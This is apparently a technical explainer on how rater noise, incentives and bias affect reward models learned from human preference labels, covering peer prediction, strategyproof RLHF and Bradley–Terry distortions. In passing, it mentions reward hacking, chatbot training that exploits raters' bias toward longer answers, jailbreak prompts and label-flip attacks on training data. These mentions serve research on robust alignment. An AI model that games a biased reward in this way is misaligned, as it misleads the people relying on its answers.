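The value p = ½ is always a solution. The right-hand side has a slope of λb/2 there, so there is no other solution up to λb = 2. Above that, p = ½ becomes unstable and two more solutions appear, which are about 0.93 and 0.07 at λb = 3. If each rater then expects the other to choose A 60 percent of the time, each will choose it 65 percent of the time. Correcting the belief to 65 percent raises the choice to 71 percent, and further corrections raise it toward 93 percent.

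When raters are paid for agreeing, choosing A pays more as more of them choose it, whereas higher turnout in an election usually makes a vote less worthwhile. If each of two raters chooses A with probability p = 0.93, they agree 87 percent of the time without having to read anything. "A" only needs to stand for something both can see at a glance, such as the longer answer.

A desire to be right doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the raters care enough about being right that, without the bonus, each would choose the better answer 73 percent of the time. With an agreement bonus such that λb = 5, there is one equilibrium in which they choose the better answer 99.7 percent of the time, and another in which they choose it only 2 percent of the time because each expects the other to choose the worse one.

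### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods base each person's payment on other people's reports without simply rewarding agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces them to work by Drazen Prelec in 2004 and by Nolan Miller and colleagues in 2005. Prelec's method requires people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, and Miller and colleagues' method requires the designer to know everyone's prior beliefs.

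Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a simpler payment for comparisons in *Carrot and Stick*. You compare answers A and B, a second rater compares a new answer, C, with B, and a third rater compares C with A. You earn a bonus if your verdict on A (win or loss) matches the second rater's verdict on C, and pay an equal penalty if it matches the third rater's verdict on C. If you find A better than B, A is probably strong and B probably weak, so C is likely to beat B and lose to A. An honest report therefore tends to earn the bonus and avoid the penalty.

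Suppose the three answers are in random order of quality and raters make no mistakes. If A is better than B, C beats B two times in three and beats A one time in three. With a bonus and penalty of 2 each, an honest rater earns 2/3 on average and a lying rater loses 2/3. If everyone always picks the first answer shown, or flips a coin, the bonus and penalty cancel out on average. Chen and colleagues prove that raters earn more when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reports the reverse of what they think, which pays the same. The proof holds for the Bradley–Terry model and any other model with i.i.d. shocks.

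However, it covers only strategies that depend on the rater's judgement of which answer is better. If every rater reports which answer is longer, their reports follow a perfectly consistent order, and each rater earns the full 2/3. Honest raters who are right 75 percent of the time earn only a quarter of that, 0.17. The scheme therefore prevents blind agreement on a position but can reward agreement on length more than honesty. Chen and colleagues tested the payment on existing data about sushi preferences and music listening, and honest reports earned more than the false ones they tried. The test doesn't show how people would behave after a few weeks of looking for an easier way to earn the money.

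Effort raises a further problem, because careful reading earns nothing if everyone else is flipping coins. Suppose the payment makes careful reading worth 30 cents when all the others are careful and proportionally less when fewer are. If the cost is again 10 cents and a share h of the raters are careful, a logit equilibrium requires

h = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.3h − 0.1))).

At λ = 50 there is one equilibrium in which nearly everyone is careful and another in which fewer than 1 percent are. At λ = 10 the only equilibrium is h = 0.80. Noise helps here because enough people read carefully by mistake to make careful reading worthwhile for the others.

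Other guarantees are also fragile. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models. It calls the assumption that everyone starts from the same beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that the assumption is unnecessary when the pool is large and diverse enough. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that most schemes make honesty best only on average. If a developer pays a bonus only for reaching a pass mark, someone whose honest score would reliably fall just short has a better chance of earning it with a dishonest report whose score is less predictable.

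Zhang and colleagues therefore require that honesty give a rater the best chance of reaching the pass mark, wherever it is set, and they devise a payment that achieves this for two-way choices. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove the same property for full rankings, using a payment based on how many pairs two raters put in the same order. But this payment rewards agreement, so raters who shared a habit of ranking by length would score very well.

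### Raters who want to steer the model

All these raters care about money or effort. Some people might instead label dishonestly to pull the finished model towards their own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one rater values only humour and another only accuracy. Answer A has half a unit of each quality, while B has three quarters of a unit of humour and no accuracy. The developer wants the answer with the greatest total value, which is A, with 1 unit against 0.75 for B.

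Suppose the first rater labels as if they disliked accuracy as much as they like humour. A then appears to be worth nothing to this rater, so its apparent total drops to 0.5 and the developer picks B. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that any method that never rewards dishonesty achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

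Their compromise is to estimate how much each rater values each quality, then take the median across raters. If five raters put weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on humour, the average is 0.38 and the median is 0.3. If the last rater exaggerates to 9, the average rises to 2 but the median stays the same. If the system can adjust each quality independently, raters gain less from lying as each supplies more labels, and the result approaches the best possible as the number of raters also grows.

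In this theory, even a dishonest rater follows the logit rule. The rater picks a false set of values, and the Bradley–Terry model generates the labels from those values, with λ fixed at 1. If precision (λ) differs between raters, it acts as a voting weight. A rater with λ = 2 chooses the better of two answers 88 percent of the time when the gap between them is 1, and the developer's estimate of that rater's values is twice as large as for an equally opinionated rater with λ = 1. A rater can therefore gain influence by making fewer errors, and an audit would not flag this. Careless raters lose influence in the same way, but their labels still affect the result. Coin-flip labels produce weights near zero, so if the two raters who care most about humour stop paying attention, the median falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

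Logit errors in the decision to lie would do more damage, because the median method ensures only that lying gains little, and a logit chooser barely responds to small differences. With a gain of 0.01 and λ = 10, someone with no other reason to be honest would choose a given lie over the truth 52 percent of the time. Even if lying gained nothing, they would still choose it 50 percent of the time.

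Most paid raters have another reason to be honest. Auditing one label in five with a $1 bonus puts 20 cents at stake on each label, far more than the influence of one label is usually worth. Steering is a more serious concern in voluntary feedback, where nobody pays for honesty and some of the feedback is adversarial, as Han and colleagues report.

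## How the noise model changes the reward that is learned

To turn labels into scores, a developer has to assume some pattern in raters' errors, whatever their cause. Under the logit rule, a higher error rate means that two answers are closer in value. If the errors follow a different pattern, the reward model can misjudge how much better one answer is than another, and sometimes which one is better.

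### Why errors are useful

Raters who never erred would always pick the better answer, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10, so a developer could learn only the order of the answers from their labels. If raters make logit errors, a developer who knows λ can also use the error rate to calculate how much better one answer is, as in the earlier example of the gamble.

Estimating a reward gap from noisy labels works best when the gap is moderate. At λ = 1, a hundred labels on a pair with a gap of 1 give an estimate with a standard error of 0.23. At a gap of 6, errors are so rare that reaching the same standard error takes about 8,000 labels.

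*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows why the order alone can mislead. A chatbot can't always tell which way of answering suits a question, so it needs a strategy that does well across many questions. The table gives values like the paper's for three equally common questions.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
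| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Error-free raters prefer the direct strategy to each of the others on two of the three questions, so it ranks first, although the cautious strategy has a higher value. With logit errors at λ = 1, raters choose the cautious strategy over the direct one in 55 percent of comparisons, because they are almost indifferent between the two on the first two questions but clearly prefer the cautious one on the third.

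Backtracking to check for mistakes may be a cautious strategy of this kind. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model act as the rater on 50 problems, and it usually preferred correct answers that went straight to the solution over correct ones that backtracked.

They also doubt that developers can use noise to measure the size of a gap. Errors may not track the strength of a preference, and even if they do, the developer has to know the relationship in advance. Some relationships don't help even when the developer knows them. Under Luce's original rule, which depends on the ratio of two values, options worth 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same labels as options worth 0.5 and 1, so the developer can't tell from the labels that the second question matters 50 times as much as the first.

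### Adding up raters who disagree

Suppose two raters prefer answer A to B by 0.2, and a third prefers B by 1. B's total value is greater by 0.6, but A would win a majority vote. λ determines which answer gets more labels.

| λ | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 45.6% |
| 5.4 | 50% |
| 10 | 58.7% |
| 100 | 66.7% |

To see why, let d be the amount by which a rater prefers A. When λd is small, the logit probability of choosing A is about ½ + λd/4. Averaged over N raters, A's share of the labels is about

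½ + (λ/4N) × (the sum of all the d's),

which is above one half only if the sum is positive. Large noise therefore approximates a comparison of total value. (McKelvey and Patty's candidates favour the policy with the greatest total benefit for the same reason.)

When λ is large, each rater's probability of choosing A is close to 1 or 0, depending only on the sign of d. A's share is then close to the fraction of raters who prefer A, so the result follows majority rule. The strength of the third rater's preference no longer matters, because the probability of choosing B cannot exceed 1.

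However, very noisy labels make B's lead harder to detect. At λ = 0.1, it would take about 40,000 labels for the lead to reach two standard errors. The approximation also sums λd rather than d, so precision again acts as a voting weight.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the grants badly, but a reward model trained on everyone's labels learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

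The learned order provably matches the order of average values if raters' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers. This condition fails here because raters differ much more about one answer than about the others. Without it, no method can always recover the order of the averages, however many comparisons it has.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value this can cost. They assume that every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater, and that each rater follows the logit rule and gives one label. In the worst case, the best answer is worth at least

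(λ/2) × (1 + e^−λ) / (1 − e^−λ)

times as much, on average, as the answer a method picks. That is 1.08 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 10, even with unlimited labels.

For instance, suppose 9 percent of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. At λ = 10, every answer wins about half its comparisons, so the labels don't distinguish A from the others, although raters value it about five times as much on average.

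Bradley–Terry can do worse than this limit, but never worse than the limit's square if the developer can pick any answer. Developers usually keep the trained chatbot close to the original, and the worst case can then grow exponentially with λ.

### Three or more answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. Training adjusts each score until the model predicts as many wins for that answer as it actually had. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. (The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often.)

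With two answers, the one preferred in most labels gets the higher score, but with three, the answer most people like best can lose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. If each person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best.

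The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. If the developer adds a near copy of blue that everyone ranks just below the original, blue wins 11 comparisons and red 9. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this clone effect as a known weakness of Borda count. It also suggests that chatbots can seem like a "safe average" partly because this kind of scoring rewards answers that many people find acceptable.

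In the original example, blue is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why training on preference labels works so well in practice if it can miss such a winner. They argue that most datasets have only one label per pair. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 100 percent, so an answer that beats all the others must get the highest score. For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing the labels with the majority's choice before training.

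The guarantee for single labels is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If a randomly chosen member of the group labels each pair of colours, blue beats both of the others 36 percent of the time and red beats both 40 percent of the time. The labels form a cycle the remaining 24 percent of the time.

Taking the majority of many labels would make blue win almost every time. But it would also give win rates of 55 percent and 95 percent the same label, which discards information about the gap. And because the labels are noisy, the option that wins most of them may not be the one most people prefer. With the three raters above and λ = 1, B would win most of a large number of labels, although two of the three raters prefer A.

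Xiao and colleagues also consider chatbots that vary their answers to reflect different tastes. If a chatbot chose each colour with probability proportional to the exponential of its learned score, it would choose red 51 percent of the time, blue 38 percent and green 11 percent. Yet 60 percent of the group like blue best, 40 percent like red best and nobody likes green best.

### Lapses and mixed precision

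Some raters also lapse and label at random. If 20 percent of labels are random, raters choose an answer that is better by 6 only 89.8 percent of the time, instead of 99.8 percent. A Bradley–Terry model without a lapse term would estimate that gap as ln(0.898/0.102), or about 2.2. Since raters can never choose the better answer more than 90 percent of the time, no estimated gap can exceed ln 9, or about 2.2.

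Raters with different values of λ distort the gaps in another way. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry model would learn about separate pairs, given unlimited labels. The last column uses the earlier mix of raters, half with λ = 4 and half with λ = 0.25.

| True gap | Learned gap with 20% random labels | Learned gap with mixed λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.66 |
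| 6 | 2.18 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 3.23 |

Both kinds of noise shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so the reward model underestimates serious failures. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would do no harm. Suppose that 80 percent of the time a risky answer is better than a safe one by 1, and the rest of the time it is worse by 6. Its true average advantage is −0.4. With 20 percent random labels, the learned advantage is +0.19, and with mixed λ it is +0.52. In both cases, the system would choose the risky answer when it should choose the safe one.

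Comparing several answers shrinks the learned gaps further. If A is better than B by 3 and B is better than C by 3, the table implies learned gaps of 1.83 for each of these pairs but only 2.18 between A and C. No set of scores fits all three gaps. The Bradley–Terry fit puts neighbouring answers about 1.46 apart, less than half the true distance.

In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of error damaged the learned reward far more than the errors themselves did. Overestimating the raters' precision, λ, is especially risky when the scale of the reward is fixed, because the scores can't shrink to compensate. At λ = 1, a rater picks an answer whose reward is lower by 3 about once in 21 comparisons. If the developer assumes λ = 3, the predicted rate is about once in 8,100, so a single such mistake counts as strong evidence against the true reward. *The Effect of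 Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) therefore recommends assuming a low λ when in doubt, since choices without mistakes are compatible with the true reward at any λ.

### Errors that more labels make worse

A shared error can reverse the order of two answers, whereas lapses and mixed precision preserve it. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but every rater overrates B by 2 because it is longer. At λ = 1, raters then choose B 73 percent of the time. The table compares this with independent errors and no bias.

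| Labels on the pair | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 11 | 95% | 5% |
| 101 | Practically always | Less than once in a million |

The logit rule fits the biased labels perfectly. With 100 labels, the developer estimates that B is better by about 1, with a standard error of 0.23. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.023, so the developer becomes more confident in the same wrong estimate.

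Training the chatbot makes the damage worse, because it favours whatever raises the score. If the quality of answers and the bias towards them are independent and have the same distribution, then on average half of any improvement in the score comes from the bias.

### Lapse and label-flip terms

A developer can allow for lapses by including the share of random labels, ε, in the predicted probability of each label, as in the earlier formula for raters' errors. Some methods instead assume that some of the raters' choices are flipped. With two options the assumptions are equivalent, since flipping 10 percent of labels has the same effect as making 20 percent of them random.

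The change reduces the influence of implausible labels on training. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, a label for an answer that scores 6 lower than its rival pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.998, where 1 is the maximum. With ε = 0.2, that strength falls to 0.02. For a label that contradicts a gap of only 1, the strength falls much less, from 0.73 to 0.50.

With the correct ε and enough labels, the estimate of a gap of 6 rises from 2.2 to 6. But estimates of large gaps are very sensitive to ε. If the developer assumes 19 percent random labels instead of 20, the estimate is 4.7, and at 21 percent no finite gap fits. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates a separate lapse rate for each rater, along with the values of the items. This suits a dataset in which a few people click at random and the rest pay attention.

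These methods are designed for independent errors, and developers usually test them on such errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers reverse a fixed share of labels chosen at random. Success in this test is little evidence that a method can handle a bias towards length. A lapse term could even reinforce such a bias, because once the model assigns a high probability to the longer answer being better, it treats the few correct labels as lapses.

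Label errors also aren't random when an attacker deliberately flips a small number of carefully chosen labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that existing methods for fixed datasets mostly address random noise, and proposes training methods that allow for a limited number of flips of any kind.

### A precision for each rater

If raters differ in precision, the noise model needs a separate λ for each rater, but ordinary training counts all their labels equally. When two responses are nearly tied, the information in a label is proportional to λ², so one label from a rater with λ = 4 carries as much information as 256 labels from a rater with λ = 0.25.

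Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each rater's precision together with the values of the items. Precision ranges from 1 for a reliable rater, through 0 for one who clicks at random, to −1 for one who reverses every preference. They tested the method on two real datasets with known answers, in which people judged which of two faces was older or which of two passages was harder to read.

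| Task | Comparisons | Pairs in the right order, ordinary Bradley–Terry | Pairs in the right order, precision for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of faces | 250,249 | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Difficulty of passages | 11,763 | 68.0% | 69.6% |

The gains are small, perhaps partly because the face dataset already excluded people who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44 percent of all raters, ordinary Bradley–Terry became much less accurate, and the models with a separate precision for each rater did best.

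Each photo appeared in about 55 comparisons, enough for most random errors to average out, but 21 percent of face pairs are still in the wrong order. Some of these pairs must involve people of nearly the same age, but many probably involve people who look older or younger than they are. Careful raters misjudge those people too, so estimating raters' precision doesn't help correct these errors.

Negative precision is useful when some raters deliberately reverse their labels, but risky when raters' tastes differ. If 27 of 100 raters consistently prefer short answers, the model may assign them negative precision and count each of their labels for a short answer as evidence for the long one.

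*PEBS* (2026) adjusts the scale and starting point of the scores for each rater. It pulls these adjustments towards the group's average so that a few odd labels don't produce an extreme correction. It also points out that an ordinary pooled model describes an average rater who may not resemble any real one.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each rater's labels by how consistent they are. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but it doesn't correct the shape of the curve. If everyone lapses 20 percent of the time, everyone gets the same weight, and the model still learns a gap of 2.2 instead of 6.

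When the problem is disagreement rather than carelessness, a reward model can learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some labels were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 percent of cases. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13 percent, with accuracy on helpfulness only 2 points lower. The range is wide where people disagree, so this method can't detect an error that everyone shares.

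### Graded labels

Another way to measure a gap is to ask raters how large it is. Developers have used the answers in at least three ways, which are not equivalent.

One way to use graded labels is to treat each grade as a probability. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the answer. Training then aims for a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Another way is to require a margin between the scores. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* sets larger margins for stronger preferences, by default in equal steps. A third way is to give strong preferences more weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme with weights of 1, 3 and 10 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A "much better" label then has ten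 times the influence of a "slightly better" one, but unlike a probability, the weight doesn't specify how large the score gap should be.

Liu and colleagues tested the first approach on two small language models, using labels from a larger reward model. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark that differed from the training data.

| Labels | Llama model | Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
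| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Graded labels help because they contain less random variation. If 75 percent of people prefer A, two-level labels are ones and zeros that average 0.75, while a rater who knows the percentage can report 0.75 directly. But the simulated labels were correct on average by design, and real raters' labels may not be. If every rater mistakenly calls an answer "much better" because it is long, a reward model will learn that error from graded labels as well as from two-level ones.

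People are also poor at putting numbers on their judgements. In experiments for *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), asking people which of two items was better usually produced fewer errors than asking them to score each item and comparing the scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids numbers by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If a rater prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, training pushes the reward gap between A and B to be larger than the gap between C and D.

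The results with human raters are more modest than the simulated ones. In the MultiPref test, Kaufmann and colleagues found improvements over Bradley–Terry mainly in safety, mathematics and questions with several equally good answers. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, in theory, a few direct numerical ratings can prevent most of the loss that comes from knowing only how raters rank the options.

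### Correcting a shared bias

To correct a shared error, the developer needs some idea of where it occurs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes assuming a lower λ for comparisons in which raters are likely to be unreliable. These comparisons then have less influence on what the model learns.

Lowering λ for less reliable comparisons works only if the model can learn the same thing from more reliable ones. On an isolated pair, it makes the error larger. If 73 percent of raters choose the longer, worse answer, the model learns a gap of 1 in that answer's favour at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the learned gap doubles to 2, because with more noise it takes a larger difference in value to produce the same majority. A low λ describes random errors, but these errors all favour the longer answer.

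*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the probability of a flipped label depend on the content of the two answers, so it could represent a tendency to choose the longer answer by mistake. But as with Chatbot Arena's style control, the labels alone can't show whether a preference for length is a mistake.

Some information has to come from outside the original labels, such as expert judgements of a sample of long and short answers. In the earlier example, where A was better by 1 but length misled everyone, the majority of 11 unbiased experts with λ = 1 would be right 95 percent of the time. If the experts also favour long answers, checking against their labels will not reveal the bias.
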